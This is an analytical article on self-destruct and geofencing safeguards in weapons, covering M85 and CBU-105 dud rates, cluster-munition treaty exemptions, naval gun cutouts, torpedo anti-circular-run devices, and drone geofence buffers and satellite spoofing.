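The setting used on these mines is unknown, but the Gator has three, ranging from 4 hours to 15 days. A short setting gives residents less time to find and pick up the mines, but the explosions may start before anyone has warned people to leave. With the longest setting, the mines would begin to explode on the twelfth day, and clearance teams following the American procedure would wait 22 days before dealing with any duds. Self-neutralization would avoid the explosions but leave intact mines around the village,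 which residents might still pick up.

### American policy on land mines

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed repeatedly since 2020. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world. In June 2022, President Biden ended the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The United States still sent self-destructing anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden policy in a memo from the renamed Department of War (2025) and issued interim rules that closely follow those of 2020.

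Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until early March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. The interim rules stay in force until he signs a replacement, so they appear to have applied when the mines landed at Kafari. Altman and colleagues wrote that the United States did not allow the use of anti-personnel mines, but the memo had already removed that Biden restriction. The images from Kafari show only anti-tank mines, which the restriction did not cover.

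Under the interim rules, every activated mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a battery that runs out in case self-destruction fails. This is stricter than the 1996 protocol, which sets no such deadline for anti-vehicle mines. The rules place no geographic limits on use. The commander of American forces in a region can authorize mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and must tell the Secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. Forces must also record where they lay mines and give civilians effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit.

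The Department of War justifies all this by the reliability of the timers and batteries, and the memo tells the services to keep checking both in their stockpiles. But the memo sets no maximum failure rate, and the protocol's limits cover only anti-personnel mines, so neither sets a numerical standard for an anti-tank mine like the BLU-91/B.

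## Self-destruct in cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called bomblets or submunitions. Those that fail to explode are, in effect, unintended mines, but the 1996 limits on mines do not cover them. By late 2007 more than 90 countries were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. Some wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device, citing tests in which fewer than 1% or 2% of them had failed.

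The main example was the M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet that, according to Human Rights Watch, experts had rated among the most reliable in existence. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the bomblet's claimed failure rate of under 1% with what deminers found in Lebanon. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, and Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organization that campaigned for the ban, published it, so its backers were not neutral in the negotiations. But the Norwegian army owned M85s, and much of the test data came from its stock.

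### How an M85 arms

A 155-millimetre shell carries 49 M85 bomblets in stacks. It opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back. Each weighs 292 grams and can pierce at least 100 millimetres of armour.

The shell spins in flight, and the bomblets keep spinning after they leave it. Each bomblet's fuze uses this spin to arm. Its detonator sits in a small slide, out of line with the striker that has to hit it. A spring-loaded pin and the tip of the striker hold the slide in place. The spin throws the pin outwards, while a ribbon unfurls in the air and its drag unscrews the striker. The slide can then move across and lock with the detonator under the striker.

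As the slide moves, it also lights a slow-burning powder delay, which is the self-destruct device. When the bomblet lands, the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, the delay should set off the same detonator 15 seconds after being lit, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

The backup therefore depends on the main fuze in two ways. The delay does not light unless the slide moves, so damage before arming disables both mechanisms. A faulty detonator also disables both. These are common-cause failures, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either mechanism is ready to work.

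Some of the damage occurs as the bomblets leave the shell. The fuze of each one sits inside the base of the next, and as a stack breaks up, one bomblet can lever against another and crush the slot that the slide moves through. Bomblets also collide, lose their ribbons or are hit by fragments from others that explode early. Too much spin can break parts of the fuze. In Norwegian tests, duds became more common once the shell was spinning faster than about 160 times a second, so firing with more propellant, which spins the shell faster, tends to leave more duds.

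### The strike sites in Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah, along with far more American bomblets that had no self-destruct device. Israel did not release its firing records, so the surveyors had to work out from the debris how many shells had landed. A shell that opens normally leaves an empty casing, usually with a crater, and a separate base section. The surveyors used these remains to count the shells, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each. Deminers then searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil for duds.

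The team confirmed 19 M85 sites and examined six in detail. Three had enough evidence for a failure rate:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Two of the surveyors' choices lowered these figures. They assumed four shells at the first site, although three was more likely and would have made the rate 12.9%. They also left out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened. Three of these at CBU 601 Alpha left another 43 duds, and counting them would have raised that site's rate to 25%.

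The selection of sites, however, biased the estimate upward. Clearance teams had reported these places because they contained duds, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would never have entered the sample. This bias is unlikely to make a true rate of 1% look like 10%. If each bomblet had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the rest, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. But the bomblets in a shell share the same spin, age and gun crew, so failures may well be concentrated in particular shells. Eight shells are also a small sample. In a later presentation, Norwegian People's Aid accepted that the true rate could be higher or lower than the study's estimate, but found very little support for 1%.

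The evidence from Iraq is weaker. British artillery fired about 100,000 M85s there in 2003, mostly around Basra. British commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail. Knut Furunes, a military bomb-disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%.

### Why the tests misled

Norway fired 9,408 of its own M85s at a test range in 2006, and 104 failed, a rate of 1.11%. The range was flat, hard gravel, which is ideal for a fuze that works by impact. The self-destruct device had very little to do:

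- 95 bomblets never armed, so neither mechanism could work.
- 35 armed but did not explode on landing. The self-destruct device set off 26 of these and failed in the other nine.
- The remaining 9,278 exploded without needing it.

A trial of more than 9,000 bomblets tested only 35 self-destruct devices, and about a quarter of those failed. With so few tests, the device's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 42%. Without self-destruct, the dud rate would have been 1.38%, only slightly higher than the recorded 1.11%.

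The study's 10% is the share of bomblets left unexploded after both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism failed. Human Rights Watch (2025), in an April statement, incorrectly gave it as the share that failed on impact.

On soft ground or under trees, more impact fuzes fail, so the backup is needed much more often. This is the study's main criticism of the tests, and it is a good one. But ground conditions cannot fully explain the failures in Lebanon, because King and colleagues describe the ground there as mostly hard and lightly vegetated.

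For every 1,000 bomblets, the Norwegian tests left roughly 10 unarmed duds and one armed dud, compared with about 50 of each in Lebanon. Higher spin in Lebanon might account for the extra unarmed duds, since the Norwegians did not use the strongest charge that longer guns can fire. The armed duds got through ejection and then failed twice on the ground, which points to faulty explosive components or to landings that did not trigger the striker. The Israeli bomblets were also about 16 years old, twice the age of the Norwegian ones, but according to the study, this probably made little difference.

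Average failure rates hid some of the problem. The Norwegian failure rate was 0.92% with the weaker charge and 1.47% with the stronger one, so whether the same bomblet met a 1% limit depended on how far it was fired. The British Ministry of Defence combined a 2.3% failure rate from its own 2005 firings in Norway with a 0.74% rate from factory acceptance tests, and reported 1.9%.

American tests of a different fuze support self-destruct more strongly. Slides from a conference of NDIA, a US defence-industry association, report that an artillery bomblet worked 97.6% of the time with its main fuze alone and 99.83% with self-destruct added, which cut failures by more than 90%. These results may not hold in combat, since the M85 had also seemed reliable before it was used in war.

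King and colleagues concede that the M85 did significantly better in Lebanon than the American bomblets without self-destruct. The local mine-action centre put the failure rate for all types at about 25%. King and colleagues could not establish how much of the improvement came from self-destruct and how much from better design, manufacture or storage.

A rough calculation suggests that the self-destruct device may have prevented many duds. If it worked in Lebanon as often as in Norway, the armed duds were only about a quarter of the bomblets that had armed and then failed on landing. Without the device, about 24% of all the bomblets would have become duds instead of 10%. That estimate rests on the same 35 devices, so it is weak evidence on its own. A comparison with a nearly identical Israeli bomblet that lacks self-destruct would be more convincing, but the team analysed only M85 sites in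 detail, although it confirmed 11 sites where the other bomblet had landed.

### Failure rate and "hazardous dud rate"

IMI, the M85's manufacturer, also advertised a much lower figure, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. A failure rate counts every bomblet that did not explode. A hazardous dud rate counts only those that armed first. King and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary test of 5,000 bomblets that leaves 350 duds, 35 of them armed:

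| | Failure rate | Hazardous dud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary test | 350 / 5,000 = 7% | 35 / 5,000 = 0.7% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 104 / 9,408 = 1.11% | 9 / 9,408 = 0.10% |
| Lebanon, rough estimate | 10% | 5% |

The choice of measure would have decided which weapons a treaty allowed. Germany proposed a limit of 1% on what it called the "dangerous dud rate", and the bomblets in the imaginary test would pass even though 7% of them fail. A US contract for a new self-destruct fuze also used this measure, allowing at most one hazardous dud in 500, according to L-3 BTFP's *Low Cost SDF for ICM Rounds*. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, IMI compared its 0.06% with rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets, which were evidently overall failure rates.

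The study objects that an unarmed dud can arm later. Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds from the 2006 tests in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling or a journey by truck. They expected to show that the duds would stay unarmed, but 18 of 93 M85s exploded. In a separate test on inert bomblets, one light hammer blow sometimes moved the slide into the armed position.

When the researchers dropped unarmed M85s 12 metres onto a steel floor, up to three times each, only 2.4% exploded, so the results do not show that unarmed duds are as dangerous as armed ones. But a child may carry a bomblet for much longer than a drop test lasts, and a measure that treats unarmed duds as harmless is wrong. The same problem affects the American claim that the mines left over from the Gulf War were harmless because they had never activated.

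Neither measure gives the number of duds left behind, which also depends on how many bomblets are fired. The mine-action centre's figures suggest that Israel fired around four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

### What the 2008 convention exempts

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, contains no maximum failure rate and no general exemption for self-destruct. France withdrew its Ogre shell, which carried 63 self-destructing bomblets, in connection with signing the treaty, as Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, records. The convention does exempt a narrower group of weapons under Article 2(2)(c). *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), a British legal text that reproduces the article, lists five conditions, all of which a munition must meet:

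- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An M85 shell fails at least the first four criteria because it carries too many bomblets, and each one is too light, cannot detect targets, and self-destructs using a powder delay instead of electronics.

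An inspector can check most of these conditions from the design, without firing thousands of rounds. The limit on the number of submunitions also limits the number of duds even if the tests were misleading, because a shell with two submunitions cannot leave more than two duds. However, the article sets no reliability standard for the self-destruct mechanism.

*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) finds that the German SMArt 155 shell qualifies. It releases two submunitions of 6 to 7 kilograms each, which descend by parachute and search 35,000 square metres with infrared sensors and radar. If one finds a vehicle that matches its stored profiles, it fires a metal slug down through the roof. If it finds nothing, it self-destructs at a set height, with a battery that runs out as a backup.

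These submunitions fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves the target after the gun fires. Under a treaty meant to protect civilians, the ability to select its own target counts in a weapon's favour. The benefit to civilians depends on the sensors, and Jenzen-Jones notes that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

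### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The American CBU-105 works similarly but falls outside the exemption. It is a guided bomb holding ten canisters, each with four disc-shaped submunitions called skeets. Each canister descends by parachute, then a rocket motor lifts and spins it. The canister then releases the skeets, which search the ground below with infrared and laser sensors.

A skeet that finds no target should self-destruct eight seconds after release, or when it falls to about 15 metres. If both triggers fail, its battery should die within minutes of landing. The manufacturer, Textron, claimed that the two triggers together were more than 99% reliable, according to Defense Mirror's *TDS Receives 257M contract for SFW from US Air Force*.

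Jenzen-Jones judges that the bomb meets the convention's three conditions on targeting, self-destruction and self-deactivation. It fails the other two, on number and weight, because it holds 40 skeets that each weigh about 3.4 kilograms. Jenzen-Jones argues that if each skeet weighed over 4 kilograms, a single canister of four, used without the bomb, would no longer count as a cluster munition.

The United States never joined the convention. From 2008 it exported only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% unexploded "after arming", and official guidance in 2011 named the CBU-105 as the only type that complied, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought the CBU-105.

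Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six CBU-105 attacks in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. Three of them left canisters with skeets still attached. At a cement factory's quarry in Amran, workers photographed one canister with all four skeets, two canisters with two skeets each, and a loose unexploded skeet.

The skeets still attached to their canisters show that the weapon failed, but they do not necessarily contradict the 1% claim. A skeet cannot arm until its canister spins up and releases it, and the American export standard uses the hazardous dud rate, which counts only failures after arming. The eight-second timer also cannot destroy a skeet that never leaves its canister, because that skeet never arms.

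The attack on Sanhan, near the capital, in May 2015 is harder to reconcile with Textron's claimed failure rate. A guard there told Human Rights Watch of seeing at least 20 unexploded skeets after the attack, and a photographer later counted at least 11 canisters, so the aircraft dropped at least two bombs. For 20 duds to be 1% of the total, the aircraft would have had to drop 50 bombs, at about $360,000 each. However, the guard's account does not establish how many of the skeets had armed, and nobody has a reliable count of the bombs used in Yemen, so a failure rate cannot be calculated to compare with Textron's.

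Skeets that did explode also hurt people. In December 2015, the wind carried canisters from a strike on the port of al-Hayma towards a fishing village, where the explosions wounded a woman and two children in their homes. Doctors had to amputate the woman's lower leg. Many of the skeets had probably either self-destructed or mistaken something else for a target, since Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles at any of the strike sites it documented. Even when the self-destruct works as designed, it can set off a skeet 15 metres above a house.

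Textron later ended production of the weapon, as Aviation Week's *Textron Kills War-driven Sensor-Fuzed Weapon In Restructuring* reported.

### Lithuania and the case for keeping cluster munitions

Lithuania reopened the argument about self-destruct when it became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In July 2024 its parliament voted 103 to 1 to withdraw (Perminas, 2024, *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions*), and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. At least 47 countries condemned it, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

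The government's formal notice, published in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), gives military and technical reasons. Russia never joined the convention and has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, so Lithuania wants the same weapons for defence and deterrence. The notice also states that "significant advancements" in cluster munitions, including self-destruct features, have reduced the danger to civilians.

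Norwegian People's Aid, which published *M85* in 2007, re-released it in September 2025 with a reply to the technical claim. The organisation said that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions, and it rejected the idea that any submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. These are strong claims to base largely on one bomblet from 1990. But the Lithuanian notice does not identify a munition or give a failure rate, and the M85's record makes it reasonable to ask for combat data before believing a test result.

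Article 2(2)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions already allowed Lithuania to buy shells like the SMArt 155, so it did not have to leave the convention to buy submunitions with advanced self-destruct. The only additional weapons it can buy after withdrawing are those that fail the article's conditions, such as shells full of small bomblets.

The military argument for cluster munitions is that they can hit many scattered targets at once, with or without self-destruct. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) reported that the Pentagon still considered them a "military necessity". Jenzen-Jones quotes an American air controller who called in 16 CBU-105s near Kirkuk in 2003 and said that they destroyed more in five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs could have. After Lebanon, Israel began switching to the M85 because the older bomblets had been worse, officials told Ynetnews.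 A country defending itself against invasion may accept duds in order to stop the invader, although in Lithuania's case many of them would probably lie on its own land.

In 2017 the United States dropped its plan to stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above 1% after 2018. New purchases now need to meet only one of three criteria, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. One is a 1% failure rate among submunitions that the carrier has properly dispensed, which again leaves out skeets stuck in their canisters. Another is that the convention does not ban the weapon. The convention exempts BONUS shells, which carry two target-seeking submunitions each, and the Army ordered 1,250 of them in 2018.

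Cluster munitions killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, 87% of them civilians, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them that year. The US Air Force is keeping its existing CBU-105s for deterrence in Korea, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW* reports that the service is gradually replacing its older area weapons with bombs that throw fragments from a single warhead and have no submunitions that could fail.

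## Geofences and other limits on where a weapon may act

A geofence limits where a weapon can be dangerous. A modern geofence does this by comparing the weapon's position with a stored map. Long before weapons could work out their own position, navies restricted guns and torpedoes by using only a direction, a depth or the angle turned since launch.

### Stops on naval guns

A gun on a crowded deck can point at its own ship. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, refers to "numerous casualties" from ships firing into their own superstructure and describes two remedies. A firing cutout lets the gun swing freely but breaks the firing circuit when the barrel points somewhere dangerous. A limit stop keeps the barrel from pointing there.

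On many guns the cutout uses a metal disc, called a cam, with raised areas that represent dangerous directions. The disc turns with the gun, and a pin slides towards or away from its centre as the barrel rises or dips. When the pin rides up onto a raised area, it moves a lever that breaks the circuit. The right shape depends on what surrounds the gun, so after installing the gun, shipyard workers sight through the barrel and cut the disc to match.

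The cutout has to act before the gun reaches the no-fire zone. The Navy required an 8-degree margin on its 40-millimetre guns because they kept firing briefly after the cutout was triggered. If a gun turns at 30 degrees a second, that margin allows about a quarter of a second. Geofences need a buffer for the same reason.

The Navy deliberately did not shape the discs to protect rigging, antennas or equipment that the crew could have moved, because it wanted to keep the field of fire as wide as possible. The discs also did not protect people close enough for the gun's blast to hurt them. On most of the larger guns, the cutout broke only the electrical firing circuit, so a crew could still fire mechanically, with only a warning light to discourage them.

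The textbook attributes the accidents to badly cut discs and poor maintenance. *System Alignment*, a later Navy text, gives the same explanation, although by then a naval laboratory was calculating the safe directions by computer. In both periods, a cutout that worked perfectly could still enforce the wrong limits.

### The accident at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end had jammed, and technicians had just repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung fully to the left and fired along the row. The defence minister told parliament some days later that it fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during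 operation Seboka*).

The gun had computerized safety boundaries, but they worked only in its electric mode. The crews were using the manual mode, in which they aim the barrel and then clamp it in position. A board of inquiry later found a broken linkage between the hand drive's selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the board also found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

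Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police both concluded that neither software nor human negligence was to blame. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun within a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it reaches the edge. Young was not on the board, and the published findings do not settle whether the end-stops were fitted. If he was right, the crew was relying on the clamp alone when the gun could have had three separate limits on its movement.

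### Torpedoes that turn back

A torpedo with a steering fault can circle back to the submarine that fired it. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged transport ship in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo curved sharply left and hit Tang about 20 seconds later, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, and only nine of the crew survived.

The torpedo's warhead armed only after a run of roughly 200 yards (about 180 metres), which took around 12 seconds. This safeguard would have protected Tang from an explosion just outside the tube, but the circle was long enough for the warhead to arm about eight seconds before it hit. Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*, records that a circling torpedo had also sunk the submarine Tullibee that March, and that the Navy never completely eliminated its Mark 14 torpedo's tendency to circle.

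The Navy responded by developing an anti-circular-run device. *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, a specification for the later Mark 37 torpedo, describes one version. A gyroscope tracks the firing direction, and if the torpedo turns 165 to 175 degrees away from that direction, electrical contacts close and shut the torpedo off. The device does not need the submarine's position, because a torpedo that circles back has to turn at least that far.

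The contacts are inside the same gyroscope that controls the torpedo's course. A jammed rudder would trigger them, but a faulty gyroscope might both send the torpedo in a circle and keep the contacts from closing, which would be a common-cause failure. The torpedo also withdraws the contacts when it begins its attack, because it may have to turn sharply to follow a target, so the limit on turning ends when the torpedo starts steering itself towards whatever it detects.

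Homing torpedoes needed a different limit because they steer towards the noise of any ship, friendly or enemy. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four* describes limits based on depth. The Mark 24, which American aircraft dropped on submarines from 1943, had a ceiling switch that disabled homing above about 40 feet (12 metres). This protected friendly ships but also prevented the torpedo from attacking an enemy submarine on the surface. The Mark 27, which submarines fired at escort ships, had a floor switch instead, to protect the submerged submarine that had launched it.

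Allied commanders evidently did not fully trust the ceiling switch, since their aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes while working alongside surface ships. One torpedo still chased the British ship HMS Biter.

### How a digital geofence works

A digital geofence replaces the metal disc with a list of coordinates. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes keep-in fences, which an aircraft must not leave, from keep-out fences, which it must not enter. Many systems combine them, for example by permitting flight over a district but not over the hospital inside it. Before the flight, someone loads the corners of each area, usually with a minimum and maximum altitude. The software then repeats four steps:

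1. It estimates the aircraft's position, usually from satellite navigation.
2. It tests whether that position is inside each boundary.
3. It predicts where the aircraft is going from its speed and direction.
4. It makes the aircraft turn, stop or end its flight before it crosses a line.

A common method for the second step is ray casting. The software draws a straight line outwards from the aircraft and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. The aircraft is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works for any closed shape, including one with deep notches, although a line that passes exactly through a corner needs special treatment.

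How a weapon should respond as it nears a geofence depends heavily on the type of vehicle. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on geofences for ground vehicles, recommends the smallest correction that will keep the vehicle inside, which may be braking or steering. A car can stop at the boundary and a quadcopter can hover there, but a winged munition has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it must begin turning well before it reaches the boundary.

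### Limits on flight and limits on strikes

A fence that limits where a weapon flies may not limit where it strikes. A drone can stay inside its permitted area and fire a missile out of it. It can also be acceptable for a munition to fly over a place it may not attack, such as a town it has to cross to reach the only place where it has permission to attack. The two naval devices differ in a similar way, since a limit stop restricts where the gun points, while a cutout lets it point anywhere but prevents it from firing in some directions.

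Enforcing a limit on where a weapon may strike requires knowing the target's position, which is harder to establish than the weapon's own. The weapon must calculate it from its own estimated position and the target's distance and direction, so errors in all three affect the result. At 5 kilometres, an error of one degree in direction shifts the target's calculated position by about 87 metres. A target that appears to be just inside the boundary may therefore be outside it.

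The strike limit also has to allow for the explosion. If fragments are dangerous for 100 metres, permitted aim points should be at least 100 metres from anything the boundary is supposed to protect. For a loitering munition, both limits matter at the end of the flight, because the munition carries its warhead into the target. A dive that begins inside the zone can end outside it if the target drives away and the munition follows.

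### Safeguard, NASA's independent monitor

Most commercial drones run the geofence and the autopilot on the same computer, using the same sensors. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues argue that if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails with it. They give the example of an American MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that stopped responding to commands in August 2010 and flew into protected airspace around Washington.

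NASA's alternative, Safeguard, is a separate box with its own computer and navigation equipment. In *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe its three nested boundaries. The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary comes before it, set back by the greatest distance the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight. The warning boundary comes first, set back from the hard boundary by that distance multiplied by a factor the operator chooses. If a drone could travel 20 metres after losing power and the factor is 1.5, the warning comes 30 metres from the hard boundary and termination at 20. Both distances grow as the drone speeds up.

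A warning normally goes to the autopilot, which can turn away and continue the mission. The terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism that might cut the motors or open a parachute, so it still works if the autopilot has caused the problem.

The NASA team tested this with an eight-rotor drone flying at 8 metres a second towards a forbidden zone above a road junction. The drone backed away after the first warning, tried to continue, and backed away twice more. The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone did not respond to the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone did not enter the zone. In another series of flights, where Safeguard only monitored the drone, Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed detections.

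The software is simple enough for unusually thorough checking. The researchers proved mathematically that many of its functions are correct, assuming exact arithmetic. Because computers round numbers, they also compared the code with the mathematical version on 500 shapes, using 200 test points for each, to check that any disagreements occurred only very close to an edge. This arrangement is appealing for a weapon because a small program that engineers can check would limit a much more complicated one that they cannot.

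However, the tests involved slow drones that could hover. Young and colleagues acknowledged that wind affects the stopping distance and that they still had to test a wider range of aircraft. Cutting the motor is also a poor last resort for a munition. Without air resistance, an object that loses power at a height of 300 metres while flying at 50 metres a second would travel another 390 metres before it landed, and one with wings may glide much further. An independent monitor would also need a way to disarm the warhead.

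### How wide the buffer has to be

For a winged munition, a reasonable estimate of the buffer has three parts:

buffer = position error + speed × reaction time + turning radius

The turning radius matters because an aircraft flying straight at the boundary moves forward by one radius before a 90-degree turn brings it parallel to the line. For a level turn,

radius = speed² / (g × tan(bank angle))

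where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Take a munition flying at 50 metres a second that needs two seconds to react and then banks at 45 degrees. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the radius is 2,500 / 9.81, or about 255 metres. With satellite navigation, the position error might be 10 metres.

Without satellite navigation, a munition has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies. If the error is 1% of the distance flown, it reaches 300 metres after 30 kilometres, which takes ten minutes at 180 kilometres per hour.

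| | With satellite navigation | After 30 km without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 10 m | 300 m |
| Reaction distance | 100 m | 100 m |
| Turning radius | 255 m | 255 m |
| Buffer | 365 m | 655 m |

These buffers take up much of a small zone. In a square 2 kilometres across, a 365-metre buffer on every side leaves 40% of the area for normal flight, and a 655-metre buffer leaves only 12%. If jamming continues, the usable area eventually disappears, so the munition needs a preset response for when that happens. A fixed buffer would avoid this, but the munition might then cross the line without detecting it.

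Speed affects the buffer more than any other setting, because the turning radius increases with the square of the speed. At 100 metres a second, the buffer with satellite navigation is about 1,230 metres, more than three times as wide as at the original speed. A tailwind also widens the buffer. The reaction and the quarter-turn take about ten seconds at the original speed, so a wind of 15 metres a second towards the boundary would carry the munition at least 150 metres further.

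A slow decision also requires a wider buffer. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) considers allowing 20 seconds for decision-making, which requires a buffer of 2,572 metres for a drone flying at 250 knots. Giving the slower munition 20 seconds instead of two would widen its buffer to 1,265 metres, too wide for the 2-kilometre square. Small zones therefore need an automatic response, because there is no time to consult an operator.

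### False satellite signals

Jamming makes a geofence less precise, but the weapon can detect that it has lost the signal. Spoofing is more dangerous because everything on board may appear to be working. The software compares a false position with a correct map, so the weapon can leave the permitted area while the software still places it inside.

Suppose a false signal makes a munition calculate that it is 5 kilometres west of its true position. If it steers to stay inside its permitted zone, it will actually patrol an area shifted 5 kilometres to the east. Keep-out areas shift in the same way, so the munition may avoid an empty field and fly over the hospital its operator meant to protect. Safeguard's independence from the autopilot would not prevent this if both used the same false signals.

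An enemy can also exploit the geofence. If the munition ditches or disarms when it leaves its zone, they may be able to trigger that response by feeding it a false position outside the zone, without having to steer it there. A designer can reduce this weakness by requiring a second source to confirm the crossing, but the munition will then take longer to respond to a real one.

Several Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states in 2026, and officials blamed Russian electronic warfare for some of these flights. After a drone struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia, a Ukrainian official said Russia was spoofing the drones so that they hit neighbouring countries instead of Russian targets (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). NATO jets shot down another drone near the Latvian town of Balvi, and Latvia's armed forces blamed Russian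 electronic warfare for that intrusion too (Карп’як, *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією*).

On 18 October a drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car but did not hurt the person inside. Ukraine apologized and said that Russian systems might have redirected the drone (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). In November at least four more drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

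These cases are weaker evidence about spoofing than they first appear. Ukraine has an obvious reason to blame Russia when Ukrainian drones go astray, although the Latvian military's statement gives Ukraine's explanation some independent support. "Electronic warfare" can also mean jamming, which would leave a drone to drift. If the drift were 1% of the distance flown, a drone that flew 800 kilometres without satellite navigation would be about 8 kilometres off course, enough to cross a nearby border. Drift is less likely to explain the October crash, because the drone reportedly entered Lithuania from the direction of Poland and crossed several districts.

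The reports also do not establish whether any of these drones carried a geofence. An ordinary keep-out fence around Latvia would have helped if the drones had bad routes but accurate position data, but not if their software calculated that they were still over Russia.

### Checking one source against another

The usual defence against spoofing is to compare the satellite position with one that does not depend on satellites. An inertial navigation system provides this by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding up the weapon's movements since launch. It receives no radio signal, so an enemy cannot jam or spoof it directly. If the satellite position jumps by 5 kilometres and the inertial system has measured no such movement, the software can reject the satellite position.

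A gradual change is much harder to detect because the software has to tolerate some disagreement as the inertial estimate drifts. If the drift is 1% of the distance travelled and the weapon flies at 50 metres a second, the allowance grows by half a metre every second. A spoofer that shifts the false position no faster than this could move the weapon 1.8 kilometres off course in an hour without exceeding the allowance. Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct their inertial drift, in which case the false signal gradually corrupts the backup too. A better inertial unit drifts less, so the allowance can be smaller, but Young and colleagues note that designers of small drones usually choose cheap, light sensors that perform less well.

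Visual navigation compares what a camera sees with stored images of the ground. It can correct the drift that an inertial system accumulates and cannot correct alone. But it needs recognizable features, so it works badly over open water, snow or uniform fields, and an ordinary camera also has trouble in darkness, fog or smoke. Shelling can change the ground until it no longer matches the stored images. A wrong match is worse than no match, because the software may replace an accurate position with a false one.

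Networks of small ground transmitters can also provide positions without satellites. NASA tested Safeguard with one such network, Locata. This approach is practical at a test site or around a friendly base, but an army can hardly install transmitters in enemy territory, and an enemy could jam their signals too.

If two position sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A third source may settle the matter if it is independent of the other two. Otherwise the designer has to choose what the weapon does when it is unsure of its position. Aborting protects people outside the zone but lets an enemy stop attacks by causing such a disagreement. Continuing lets the attack go ahead, but the geofence then gives little assurance that the weapon will act only inside the zone.

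### What a correct geofence cannot do

Even with perfect navigation, a geofence can fail because someone entered the wrong boundary. A mistyped coordinate can put a village inside the permitted area, and Safeguard would enforce that boundary as reliably as a correct one. Young and colleagues consider these stored boundaries the most complex and error-prone of the limits loaded before flight, and they borrow data-checking standards from commercial aviation.

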